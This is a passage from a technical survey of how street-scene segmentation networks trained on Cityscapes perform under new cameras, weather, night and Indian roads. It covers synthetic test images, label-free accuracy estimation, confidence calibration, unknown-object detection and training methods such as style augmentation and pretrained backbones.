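A team can avoid labelling new images by generating images to match existing labels. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, with an add-on they trained on Cityscapes images to make the pictures follow a label map. They gave this system the label maps of the Cityscapes validation images, with descriptions ending in "in fog", "in night" or "in india". Unlike the edited photographs described earlier, each image is generated from scratch, which takes about four seconds. The label map used to generate it serves as the ground truth.

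The team ran 40 networks, all trained only on Cityscapes, on the generated images and on real ones from ACDC and IDD. The figures are correlations between the two sets of mIoU scores, for two versions of Stable Diffusion and for older generators:

| Condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL (larger version) | Older generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
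| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| India | 0.71 | 0.93 | – |

(The older generator for fog is a physical simulation. The one for the other conditions had learned from real images of bad weather.)

The fair baseline for choosing between networks is the ordinary Cityscapes score, which requires no extra work. At night, its correlation with the real scores was less than half that of scores on generated images, so the generator helps a great deal. In fog, the Cityscapes score's correlation was 0.78, slightly better than with Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, and only the larger version of Stable Diffusion was worth the effort. About 500 generated images, which take little more than half an hour to make, were enough for stable results.

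As with the edited photographs, a user cannot tell from an accurate ranking of networks how far a score will fall. Rankings for single classes are also less reliable than those for the mean. For Indian streets, the correlation was 0.86 for person, 0.19 for bus, 0.00 for vegetation and −0.16 for bicycle, so the test would not help someone choose the network that best finds bicycles there. Loiseau and colleagues point out that bicycles are rare in the Indian images, as buses are in the night images, where the correlation for bus was 0.32.

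The generator is also limited to changing how a scene looks. An "Indian" image uses a label map from Frankfurt, Münster or Lindau and keeps the street layout and traffic found there, so the test leaves out auto-rickshaws and muddy roadsides. As in the edited photographs, generated snow can hide what the label map describes, which Loiseau and colleagues acknowledge.

More realistic images do not guarantee a better test. The FID, a common measure of realism, compares image features between two collections, with lower values meaning a closer resemblance. Measured against real night images, ordinary daytime Cityscapes photographs had an FID of 237, the older generator's images 254 and the Stable Diffusion images 180. By this measure, the older generator's night scenes looked less like real ones than the daytime photographs did, but scores on them predicted how models ranked on real images almost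 as well as scores on the Stable Diffusion images. The images in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026), also made from Cityscapes, are closer to ACDC than earlier artificial test sets are in most kinds of weather, but that alone does not make them better for choosing a model.

The correlation also depends on which networks a team includes. For the same type of simple artificial fog, Loiseau and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 with real fog, while Agnihotri and colleagues found 0.35 with another set of networks. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that each network's worst score among their 15 artificial distortions predicted the ACDC results slightly better than its average score did.

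Generators can also add unfamiliar objects. Loiseau and colleagues added 42 kinds, including armchairs and zebras, to Cityscapes scenes to test whether networks detect unknown objects. On 656 images they picked by hand for realism, the results had a correlation of around 0.8 with those from a test on real images. The correlation was somewhat lower on all 23,040 images, which included failures such as floating animal heads.

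### Estimating accuracy from the model's own output

The easiest approach uses the probabilities that the network already produces. If these were accurate on average, the mean of the highest probability at each pixel would equal the share of pixels classified correctly. Networks are usually overconfident, so the estimate needs a correction learned on labelled images. One method sets a threshold using the Cityscapes validation images. If the network classifies 95% of their pixels correctly, the threshold is chosen so that the highest probability exceeds it at 95% of pixels. If the highest probability exceeds that threshold at only 70% of pixels in the new footage, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

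Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, extend such methods to measures other than accuracy. Their tool, MOVAL, learns a separate correction for each class, because a single one is dominated by the common classes. It then estimates a class's overlap score from sums of probabilities. Suppose a network labels 1,000 pixels as person, with a corrected probability of 0.8 on average, so about 800 should be right. Over the whole image, the probabilities for person add up to 1,100, which is the expected number of person pixels. The estimated IoU is then

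800 / (1,000 + 1,100 − 800) = 62%

MOVAL more than halved the error of earlier estimates for segmentation. Its tests used MRI scans of brains, hearts and prostates, with shifts between hospitals and scanners and at most three classes. Street scenes with 19 classes are probably harder.

The estimates become much worse when the new data differ strongly from the old. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise ten kinds of object, some of them a hundred times rarer in training than others, and tested it only on the two rarest. The estimated accuracy was off by 27 points on average with earlier methods and by 22 points with separate corrections for each class. The errors are large because every correction comes from the old data and assumes that a given probability means the same on the new data. That assumption may not hold on unfamiliar footage, and the next section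 examines it for street scenes.

Another approach computes the score from existing labelled images, giving more weight to those that resemble the new footage. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such methods commonly assume that only the inputs have changed and that the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same. This assumption fails when a new team defines the classes differently. The weighting also needs some overlap between the old and new images, which is missing for night footage because Cityscapes has no night images.

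Some recent models estimate the quality of their own output. Segment Anything, a general model that outlines objects, predicts the IoU of each outline it draws. *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* (2026) tests these predictions on 126 potholes outlined by hand, and reports an average predicted IoU of 95% and a measured one of 78%. The correlation between the two was 0.57, so the predictions were only a rough guide to which outlines were bad.

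Finding the wrong pixels is harder still. *SegAssess* (2025) describes a network that checks finished building outlines and marks the errors. Its F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) is about 92% for correct building pixels, but only 38% to 47% for pixels the outline missed or wrongly included. An older method scored 21% to 27% on these errors, so progress has been fast, but such error maps can't yet replace hand-made labels.

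### A second network as the reference

Many users now have a much stronger model than the one they want to test, and can treat its output as ground truth. This has worked well in medicine, where *Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data* (2025) uses a general segmentation model to estimate the scores of specialised ones, and reports small errors and high correlations on six datasets.

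The two networks may make the same mistakes, which would inflate the score. *Feasibility of Indoor Frame-Wise Lidar Semantic Segmentation* (2026) gives an example from lidar scans of rooms. A network that had learned from a large image model scored an mIoU of 56.5% against software-made labels but only 35.8% against human-made ones. The paper attributes the gap to errors in the image model's labels and poor alignment at thin structures and edges. Because the network had learned from similar labels, it probably repeated some of their errors, which the test against software-made labels then counted as correct. Overall pixel accuracy was about the same in both tests, so the inflation must have come mainly from small or rare classes.

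If the second network has different weaknesses, the score tends to be too low, because the tested model loses points wherever the reference is wrong. A user can't tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low. A strong model with a different design and different training data is a safer reference, but both models may still fail in the same places at night or in fog.

### Correcting a cheap score with a few labels

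Any of these scores becomes more useful if the user labels a small random sample of the new images. The sample shows how far the cheap score is off, and the cheap score shows whether the sample was unusually easy or hard. A standard formula from survey statistics combines them:

estimate = T + β · (C_all − C_sample)

The estimated average true score over all frames is T + β × (C_all − C_sample). T is the average true score in the sample, C_sample is the average proxy score in the sample, and C_all is the average proxy score over all frames. β is the slope of a line fitted to the sample that predicts the true score from the proxy score. Suppose 40 labelled frames have a true score of 58% and a proxy score of 80%, while the proxy score over all 4,000 frames is 76%. The sample was slightly too easy, so with a slope of 0.9 the estimate drops to 58 + 0.9 × (76 − 80) = 54.4%.

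The reduction in labelling depends on the correlation r between the two scores across images. For the same margin of error, the number of labels needed is multiplied by about 1 − r². The correlation of 0.57 measured for potholes cuts labelling by roughly a third, and a correlation of 0.9 would cut it by about four fifths. The formula applies to scores computed per frame and then averaged, and frames from the same drive still provide less information than independent ones.

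## Whether the model's confidence warns of its errors

A network's confidence in a pixel's label is the highest probability it assigns to any class at that pixel. A user could use confidence to spot individual errors as well as to estimate accuracy. Both uses depend on whether a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy on new footage as on Cityscapes.

### Expected calibration error

A network is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the pixels it labels with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure of this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Software sorts the pixels into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

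ECE = Σ (n_i / N) · |accuracy_i − confidence_i|

Here n_i is the number of pixels in bin i and N is the total. With made-up numbers and only two bins:

| Images | Share of pixels (%) | Average confidence (%) | Correct (%) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, high confidence | 80 | 98 | 97 | 0.8 |
| Cityscapes, low confidence | 20 | 70 | 66 | 0.8 |
| New footage, high confidence | 70 | 97 | 80 | 11.9 |
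| New footage, low confidence | 30 | 68 | 44 | 7.2 |

The ECE is 1.6 points on Cityscapes and 19.1 on the new footage. Because this network is overconfident in every confidence bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On the new footage, these are 88.3% and 69.2%.

Ordinary ECE counts all pixels equally, so road, building and sky dominate it. *DA-Cal* (2026), which tests calibration methods on the shift from Cityscapes to ACDC, therefore balances the classes before computing ECE.

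Confidence can warn of errors only if wrong pixels have lower confidence than correct ones, and a low expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee this. A network that was right on 90% of pixels and gave every pixel a confidence of 90% would have an ECE of zero, but no confidence threshold could separate its correct pixels from its wrong ones.

### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling. It divides the network's raw outputs z by a single number T before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

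p = softmax(z / T)

The user chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled images the network has not trained on. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. The class with the highest output stays the same, so the predicted labels and the mIoU do not change.

Suppose only two classes matter at a pixel and their outputs differ by 4. The softmax then gives the leading class a confidence of 98%. If such pixels in Cityscapes are correct only 95% of the time, dividing the outputs by a temperature T of 1.36 lowers the confidence to match. If such pixels in night images are correct 75% of the time, T would need to be 3.64. With the Cityscapes value, the network's confidence at the night pixels would still be 95%.

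### From Cityscapes to India and bad weather

The main study of this problem on street scenes is *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation: Are We on the Right Track?* by de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023). They compared older ResNet networks with three families of transformers (SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer) and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. They tested the models, all trained on Cityscapes, on IDD and ACDC, scored only the 19 Cityscapes classes, and set aside some Cityscapes validation images to fit temperatures.

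They published exact figures for several versions, without temperature scaling:

| Network | mIoU, Cityscapes (%) | mIoU, IDD (%) | mIoU, ACDC (%) | ECE, Cityscapes (points) | ECE, IDD (points) | ECE, ACDC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.6 | 65.7 | 60.6 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 20.1 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 21.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.5 | 57.2 | 46.7 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 19.6 |
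| Segmenter | 76.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 18.6 |

ResNet-50 and Segmenter score almost the same on Cityscapes. On ACDC, Segmenter scores 16.5 points higher, but its calibration is only one point better. Newer designs are therefore more accurate in bad conditions, but their confidence is not a much better guide to when they are wrong.

De Jorge and colleagues report that from Cityscapes to ACDC, mIoU error (100 minus mIoU) grew about twofold for the recent networks and threefold for the ResNets, while expected calibration error (ECE) grew about fortyfold for all of them. These multiples are relative to the best network's error on Cityscapes; each network's own ECE in the table is 11 to 30 times as high on ACDC as on Cityscapes. The ECE multiples are large partly because the Cityscapes values are tiny. The absolute ECE on ACDC, around 20 points, matters more to a user.

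Calibration error is much smaller on IDD. ResNet-50 lost 19 points of mIoU there, but its ECE was about 5 points, so its confidence fell along with its accuracy. This suggests that confidence is more trustworthy on unfamiliar daytime streets than at night or in bad weather. But the test left out auto-rickshaws and everything else without a Cityscapes class, which are among the objects a network is most likely to mislabel in India.

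Temperature scaling fitted on Cityscapes lowered the calibration error somewhat, most of all for SegFormer, but it remained far higher on IDD and ACDC than on Cityscapes. The team then tried two more flexible methods:

- **One temperature per group of images.** The software sorts the calibration images into 16 groups by appearance and gives a new image the temperature of the nearest group. This helped little when all the groups came from Cityscapes, because a night image has no similar group to join. It worked well when the groups included images from IDD and ACDC.
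- **One temperature per pixel.** A small extra network looks at the photograph and the raw outputs, and sets a temperature for each pixel. Even when trained only on Cityscapes images, this clearly improved calibration on ACDC. For some networks, it beat a single temperature fitted on ACDC itself.

De Jorge and colleagues also prove that calibrating two groups of images separately can make the combined ECE worse. If a network is 10 points too confident on one group and 10 points too cautious on the other, the errors can cancel in the combined ECE. A user should therefore compute ECE separately for day, night and each kind of weather, since a good overall ECE may hide poor calibration in individual conditions.

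### Finding wrong pixels and unfamiliar images

To test whether confidence ranks pixels usefully, de Jorge and colleagues discarded the least confident pixels step by step and tracked the accuracy of the rest. The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, summarises the result:

PRR = (A_network − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

Each A is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of pixels discarded. Discarding all the misclassified pixels first gives a PRR of 100%, and discarding pixels in random order gives 0%.

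On Cityscapes, the ResNets ranked their errors better than the newer networks did, but on ACDC the newer networks were ahead. Mask2Former, which predicts whole regions and a class for each, was the best on Cityscapes but fell well behind on ACDC. A user therefore can't choose a network for its error detection by testing it on Cityscapes. The per-pixel temperatures also sharply improved the ranking of errors on ACDC.

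A second test measured how well low average confidence across a whole image identifies that image as unfamiliar. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen image from IDD or ACDC has lower average confidence than a randomly chosen Cityscapes image. Random guessing would score 0.5. The networks scored from about 0.4 to nearly 1, so at least one was slightly more confident on the unfamiliar images. A small ResNet-18 scored highest, and networks with a higher mIoU generally scored lower.

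This result makes sense because the test counts every IDD and ACDC image as unfamiliar, including those that a good network segments well. A network that segments rainy scenes accurately should lose less confidence on them. The trade-off would be harmless if confidence fell as much as accuracy, but the ECE on ACDC shows that it falls much less. A small network whose confidence drops more readily could run alongside the main one to flag unfamiliar images, as the reconstruction error described earlier does.

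### The BRAVO challenge

Newer backbones have improved these results. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition that scored accuracy, calibration and the detection of unknown objects together. In one track, models could be trained only on Cityscapes. The test images came from ACDC, from a collection of real scenes with unusual objects, and from Cityscapes validation images with added raindrops, lens flare or strange objects, or with altered road surfaces.

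The winning team fine-tuned DINOv2, a backbone pretrained on a very large image collection without labels, and added only a single linear layer as the decoder. It scored 77.9 on the combined index, against 61.2 for the runner-up. The following figures are averages over all the test sets except the real scenes with unusual objects. The last column shows how many wrong pixels slip through when the confidence threshold lets 95% of correct pixels pass:

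| Network | mIoU (%) | ECE (points) | Wrong pixels that pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 76.7 | 2.1 | 38.2 |
| PixOOD | 73.6 | 10.0 | 38.3 |
| DINOv2, small | 66.9 | 2.5 | 43.8 |
| DeiT III, small | 64.8 | 1.8 | 52.8 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 57.4 | 4.1 | 71.5 |

With the winning network, an alarm that flags 5% of the correct pixels also flags about 62% of the wrong ones. If 50,000 of a million pixels were wrong, it would flag 30,900 wrong pixels and 47,500 correct ones, so about two in five flagged pixels would be errors. With SegFormer-B5, an alarm that flags the same share of correct pixels flags only 28.5% of the wrong ones.

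ECE is a poor basis for choosing a score to warn of errors. The small DINOv2 and the small DeiT III have the same size and decoder, but DeiT III was trained on a much smaller image collection. DeiT III has the lower ECE, but more of its errors go undetected. PixOOD has by far the highest ECE in the table, but it ranks its errors as well as the winner does. Its ECE is high because its score is not meant as a probability of being correct.

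The decoder mattered too. With a Mask2Former decoder on an even larger DINOv2, 79.4% of wrong pixels passed. The winning team says this version had the highest mIoU of all, but the published table lists it at only 49.1%.

The low ECE values do not mean the problem on ACDC has gone away. SegFormer-B5 has an ECE of 4.1 points here, against 21.4 on ACDC alone in the 2023 study. Most of the BRAVO images are edited Cityscapes photographs, so the camera and the kind of streets match the training data, and the scoring leaves out pixels hidden by flare or unknown objects. DINOv2's ECE is about half of SegFormer's under the same rules, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than a comparison with the ACDC figure would suggest. UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) kept these test images and the Cityscapes-only track, and added a track for models trained only on synthetic images.

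### Corrupted Cityscapes images

Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, measured how well a temperature fitted on clean images works on damaged ones. They trained five networks on Cityscapes, averaged their probabilities, fitted the temperature on 50 clean validation images and tested it on 400 others. Each of the 400 had one kind of damage: noise, blur, brightening, JPEG compression or artificial fog. The Dice score in the table measures overlap, as IoU does, but is more lenient.

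| Images | Dice (%) | ECE before (points) | ECE after (points) | Error near outlines before (points) | Error near outlines after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.1 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 13.6 | 6.9 |
| Mild damage | 77.2 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 7.3 |
| Strong damage | 68.2 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 19.0 | 10.9 |

Temperature scaling removed three quarters of the ordinary ECE on clean images but only 15% to 29% on damaged ones, which fits the 2023 finding. However, the remaining ECE of 1.1 points on clean images may be unusually low. It rose to 3.9 points under mild damage, although accuracy barely changed and ECE rose only from about 3.5 to 4 points with several other correction methods in the study.

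The last two columns give more weight to pixels near object outlines, where many mistakes occur. By that measure, the same temperature removed nearly half the error on all three sets of images. Temperature scaling therefore helps on new images, but it leaves a large error when the images are badly damaged.

Averaging the probabilities from five networks also helped, reducing ECE under strong damage to 8.7 points, from 15.3 for a single network. Averaging lowers confidence at pixels where the networks disagree. Averaging the raw outputs instead gave an ECE of 12.4 points.

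More flexible corrections can do harm by changing the predicted labels. One of them, which fits 8,400 parameters on those 50 images, relabelled 11.1% of pixels under strong damage and lowered the Dice score from 68.2% to 57.7%. Temperature scaling and other methods that preserve each pixel's highest-scoring class avoid this risk.

All these images come from the same camera and streets as Cityscapes, and the brightness change only makes them lighter. The study therefore does not test calibration at night, when it is needed most.

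### Why unknown objects can look certain

A model limited to the 19 Cityscapes classes must mislabel a water tank or a cow. Its confidence can still be high, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs. Outputs of 8 for car and 5 for motorcycle give car 95%, and so do outputs of 3 and 0. The second pair may mean that the object resembles neither class, but making the probabilities add up to one removes this information, and changing the softmax temperature cannot recover it.

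De Jorge and colleagues tested how well confidence identifies objects of unknown classes in IDD, including auto-rickshaws, billboards and guard rails. Mask2Former did best, but for most networks, a random pixel of an unknown class had lower confidence than a random pixel of a known one only about 70% to 80% of the time.

Specialised detectors of unknown objects use more than the highest probability. RbA, short for "rejected by all", looks for regions that don't fit any of the known classes. PixOOD compares each pixel's features with those of the training classes. Some methods also train on images of other objects as examples of unknown ones. In BRAVO, the DINOv2 version with a Mask2Former decoder was the best at detecting unknown objects, although it was poor at flagging its ordinary mistakes. At a threshold that caught 95% of unknown-object pixels, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of other pixels,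 compared with 12.9% for the overall winner. Scores for the two tasks were unrelated across all entries, so a user who needs both kinds of warning has to test them separately.

### Unknown objects on Indian roads

In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues (2025) tested such detectors where the camera and the scene also change. Their dataset, ISSU, shows crowded Indian roads with objects such as tyres, animals, rubble, traffic cones and deep potholes. It has 980 test photographs taken in the same way as its training images, and 1,140 labelled video frames from a cheap dashcam. Auto-rickshaws are so common that the team left them out of the score instead of counting them as unknown.

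The table gives the share of unknown-object pixels that each detector found when it wrongly flagged 5% of the other pixels:

| Detector | Photographs, trained on Cityscapes (%) | Photographs, trained on ISSU (%) | Dashcam, trained on Cityscapes (%) | Dashcam, trained on ISSU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 33.2 | 50.9 | 25.5 | 26.2 |
| RbA | 70.5 | 93.6 | 46.2 | 75.2 |
| RbA with example objects | 78.9 | 95.9 | 54.4 | 76.6 |
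| UNO with example objects | 79.1 | 96.9 | 70.3 | 84.8 |

UNO, the best of the four, scored 96.9% on the photographs when trained on local images. Its score fell by 12 points when it was tested on dashcam footage instead, by 18 when it was trained on Cityscapes instead, and by 27 when both changed.

Even when the detector finds 79% of the unknown-object pixels, nearly three quarters of its warnings are false. Unknown objects cover about 2.2% of the pixels in the photographs and known classes about 90%, so the detector flags 1.7% of the image correctly and 4.5% wrongly. The share of false warnings would be higher on ordinary drives, where such objects are rarer.

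Raising the detector's sensitivity produces too many false warnings for it to be useful. To find 95% of the unknown pixels in the photographs, the Cityscapes-trained UNO also had to flag 93% of the known pixels. When Laskar and colleagues counted those false warnings as segmentation errors, the model's mIoU on the known classes fell from 68.1% to 12.0%. With local training, UNO flagged only 3% of the known pixels at the same detection rate.

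The results were much better when the team scored only the road surface and the unknown objects. The Cityscapes-trained PixOOD found 95% of the unknown pixels while wrongly flagging 5.1% of the road in the photographs and 10.8% in the dashcam frames. The locally trained version was hardly better, at 4.3% and 10.1%. PixOOD probably transferred so well because road looks similar everywhere. The other Cityscapes-trained detectors still wrongly flagged 69% or more of the road. The test takes the road area from hand-made labels, but a vehicle would have to find the road itself.

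Even a locally trained detector performs worse in darkness and bad weather. When set to find 95% of unknown pixels, RbA with example objects wrongly flagged 3.4% of known pixels by day and 74.4% in low light, which here includes rain and fog. Small objects are also harder to find than large ones.

### Setting an alarm for one's own camera

A user with some labelled local images can fit the temperature on those instead of on Cityscapes. In the 2023 study, calibrating on images from the new setting greatly reduced the ECE there. Kirscher and colleagues found that results on Cityscapes changed little beyond about 25 images. The local images are best taken from many different drives.

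The next step is to choose a confidence threshold on the same images and test it on separate drives. The useful figures for each lighting condition are the share of wrong pixels and the share of correct pixels that fall below the threshold. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) sets the threshold at each image's median uncertainty. This works for comparing methods, but it flags half of every image, whether the predictions are good or bad, so it can't serve as a warning. On ordinary Cityscapes images, ten decoders sharing one backbone gave the best confidence estimates in the paper's comparison, but processing was much slower.

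A user can also choose the threshold with conformal risk control, which uses labelled images to keep the average error below a set limit. Its guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* reports that a shift in the data weakens both this method and simpler filtering by uncertainty, and recommends continuous monitoring and recalibration.

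Low confidence is a good enough warning for selecting frames to label or sending doubtful images to a person, provided the images are taken in daylight, the model has a strong pretrained backbone, and the threshold has been tested locally. It works best for confusion between known classes. A car can't safely rely on everything above the threshold, since more than a third of wrong pixels scored above it even with the BRAVO winner.

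A warning based on the model's confidence is most likely to fail at night, when networks remain confident even though their accuracy drops sharply, and on unknown objects that resemble a known class. It can also miss errors caused by different class definitions, such as muddy Indian roadsides labelled as road. For these cases, a user needs local labels or another sensor.

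## Training choices that narrow the gap

An alarm can show a user where a Cityscapes model fails, but reducing those failures requires better training. Users have four main options. Varying the look of the training images takes only computing time. Using a backbone pretrained on web images usually requires more memory and a faster processor. Adding other labelled street datasets requires reconciling their class lists. Using local images requires recording them and perhaps labelling some.

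### Varying the look of the training images

Simple random colour changes recovered 6.3 points on BDD100K in the test by Cygert and colleagues. Style transfer goes further. It gives a training photograph the overall look of another picture but leaves every object in place, so the labels still apply. A common method, adaptive instance normalisation, works on the network's features. In each channel, it replaces the photograph's mean and spread with those of the other picture:

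x′ = σ_s · (x − μ) / σ + μ_s

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the photograph, and μ_s and σ_s are the same statistics in the style picture. If a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in a daytime photograph, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in a night picture, a value of 14 becomes 4, because each value is one standard deviation above its own picture's mean.

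Schwonberg and Gottschalk describe several sources of styles. Many methods take them from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. One method uses paintings but leaves out very simple and very complex ones, because those made the results worse. Another needs no extra pictures, because it searches for the means and spreads that are hardest for the network.

Newer methods take the style from words. *LASA* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. For each pixel of a car, the method looks up a phrase such as "a car in rain" and translates it into target values for the image features. It then gives the lowest target to the pixel with the lowest feature value, the second lowest target to the pixel with the second lowest value, and so on. For example, if three pixels have feature values of 5, 1 and 3 and the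 targets are 10, 20 and 40, the new values are 40, 10 and 20. This changes the values but keeps their pattern across the image. The finished model skips this step, so it runs no slower.

The following networks all use the ResNet-50 design and learned only from Cityscapes labels:

| Method | What guides the new styles | BDD100K (%) | Mapillary Vistas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBN-Net | none, only normalisation | 48.6 | 57.0 |
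| WildNet | outside images | 50.9 | 58.8 |
| SHADE | mixtures of styles in the training set | 51.0 | 60.7 |
| FAMix | text | 54.1 | 58.7 |
| SCSD | text | 52.3 | 62.5 |
| LASA | text | 55.0 | 64.8 |

WildNet and SHADE beat IBN-Net by 2 to 4 points, and LASA beats it by 6 to 8. But LASA's backbone starts from CLIP's weights, and *Do We Need Perfect Data?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that the FAMix and SCSD backbones do too. Part of these three methods' lead therefore probably comes from CLIP's much broader pretraining.

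IBN-Net is already designed to be robust, so the gain over a plain network would be larger than the table shows. *Empirical Generalization Study* (Piva, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2023) compared several methods on one network design, a ResNet-101 with a DeepLabv2 decoder. WildNet beat plain Cityscapes training by 9.4 points on WildDash, 5.8 on IDD and 1.5 on KITTI. This order makes sense, since WildDash images vary widely and KITTI images look much like Cityscapes images.

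Style variation suits Cityscapes because its images are so uniform, but it can do harm when the training data is more varied. When Piva and colleagues trained on Mapillary Vistas labels instead, WildNet scored more than 5 points lower on the same three datasets than plain training did. They suspect that such a varied collection has no typical style for the method to estimate and change.

Image generators can add weather and darkness that no photograph in the training set shows. The evidence comes from networks trained on computer-game images, so it only suggests what a Cityscapes user might gain. One of these networks scored 38.3% on ACDC. Adding generated street scenes raised this to 44.0%, and a training method by Kim and colleagues raised it to 46.6%. Objects in generated images typically do not quite follow the outlines in the label map, so the method gives extra weight to pixels near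 outlines where the network is unsure. A network trained on real photographs would probably gain less, because part of the improvement must come from making game images look more realistic.

### Backbones pretrained on web images

As in DINOv3, a frozen backbone keeps its general features during training on Cityscapes. Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, describe a recent model of this kind, called SIFR. It processes an image as follows:

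1. The photograph goes through two frozen backbones. CLIP is good at telling what things are, and DINOv2 is good at fine structure.
2. A small trained module merges the two sets of features. It also separates coarse from fine patterns with a Fourier transform and learns which of them to weaken, because changes of light and weather mostly affect the coarse ones.
3. A trained decoder turns the merged features into regions and assigns each region one of the 19 classes.

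CLIP's text network, which is also frozen, helps the decoder by turning each class name into a vector t. During training, the software compares these vectors with the vector v of each pixel:

p_k = exp(v · t_k / 0.07) / Σ_j exp(v · t_j / 0.07)

Here p_k is the probability of class k, and an extra loss trains the model to give the correct class a high probability. If a pixel's similarity is 0.30 to "road" and 0.20 to "sidewalk", and the other classes have negligible probability, the probability of road is 81%. The class names connect the 19 classes to what CLIP learned from captions.

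Training takes fairly little compute because so much of the model is frozen. It runs for 30,000 steps of four images each on two consumer graphics cards, and uses less than a tenth as many image crops as a typical Cityscapes recipe.

Bai and colleagues list these results for models with Cityscapes as the only labelled street data. IBN-Net is the older network, and the others use large pretrained backbones. A dash means that the comparison has no ACDC scores for that model. All figures are mIoU in percent:

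| Model | Year | BDD100K | Mapillary Vistas | ACDC fog | ACDC night | ACDC rain | ACDC snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBN-Net | 2018 | 48.6 | 57.0 | 63.8 | 21.2 | 50.4 | 49.6 |
| FADA | 2024 | 65.1 | 75.9 | 80.2 | 57.4 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| MFuser | 2025 | 65.6 | 78.1 | – | – | – | – |
| DepthForge | 2025 | 66.2 | 75.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Causal-Tune | 2026 | 66.3 | 76.1 | – | – | – | – |
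| SBGen | 2026 | 66.0 | 77.9 | – | – | – | – |
| SIFR | 2026 | 67.6 | 78.5 | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 |

SIFR scores 19 points higher than IBN-Net on BDD100K, 21 higher on Mapillary Vistas and 37 higher at night. Without the two modules it introduces, SIFR still scores 65.6% on BDD100K and 76.2% on Mapillary Vistas, so about nine tenths of the gain on those datasets comes from the backbones and the modern decoder. The six newer models are also within 3 points of one another on both datasets. For a user, a strong backbone matters much more than the choice among these training methods.

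The new scores match or beat some older local references. In *MSeg*, Lambert, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained an HRNet on BDD100K's own labels, and it scored 63.4% on that dataset. SIFR scored 4 points higher without using any BDD100K labels. In fog, rain and snow, SIFR is also roughly level with or above the HRNet that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on ACDC's labels, but at night it is 7 points behind. The two sets of ACDC scores may come from different images, so small differences mean little. A fair local reference for SIFR would use the same backbones and would probably score higher than HRNet, so some avoidable loss remains by day too.

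The comparison does not include Cityscapes scores, so it does not show each model's drop. The drop has probably shrunk, though, because Cityscapes scores had much less room to rise.

### Whether the test streets are still unseen

A backbone pretrained on a huge collection of web images has almost certainly processed photographs of American streets, snow and night traffic, though without segmentation labels. These scenes are therefore not entirely new to the model, although tests of domain generalisation assume they are.

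Some methods for training networks on video-game images also borrow styles from real photographs. In their survey, Schwonberg and Gottschalk consider this reasonable in practice but unfair in comparisons, because the extra photographs give the network a substitute for the real street images it will be tested on. The same argument applies to backbones pretrained on web data.

Web pretraining gives a model features that work in many places, but the model still needs labelled street images to learn to use them for segmentation. In *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation*, Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested a large pretrained model without any segmentation training, and it averaged only 27.2% on ACDC, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas. Another model, CAT-Seg, scored 31.6% on street scenes with the 19 classes when they trained it on 118,000 labelled everyday photographs,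 and 49.3% when they trained it on 3,000 Cityscapes images in which only seven classes had labels.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the link between words and image regions becomes less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. For instance, the areas that match the word "sky" spread to unrelated parts of the picture.

For someone with a new camera, whether a benchmark is fair matters less than how well it predicts performance on their own images. BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas have been online for years, so copies of their images may be in the web-collected data used to train a backbone. New footage cannot be in the training data of a backbone that was trained before the footage was recorded. Published scores may therefore be slightly too optimistic for self-collected data, though the comparisons above do not measure by how much.

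### Whether small models keep the gain

Large backbones may be too slow for a vehicle's computer. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. In the ordinary form, the student learns from the labels and the teacher at the same time:

loss = segmentation loss + ‖teacher features − student features‖²

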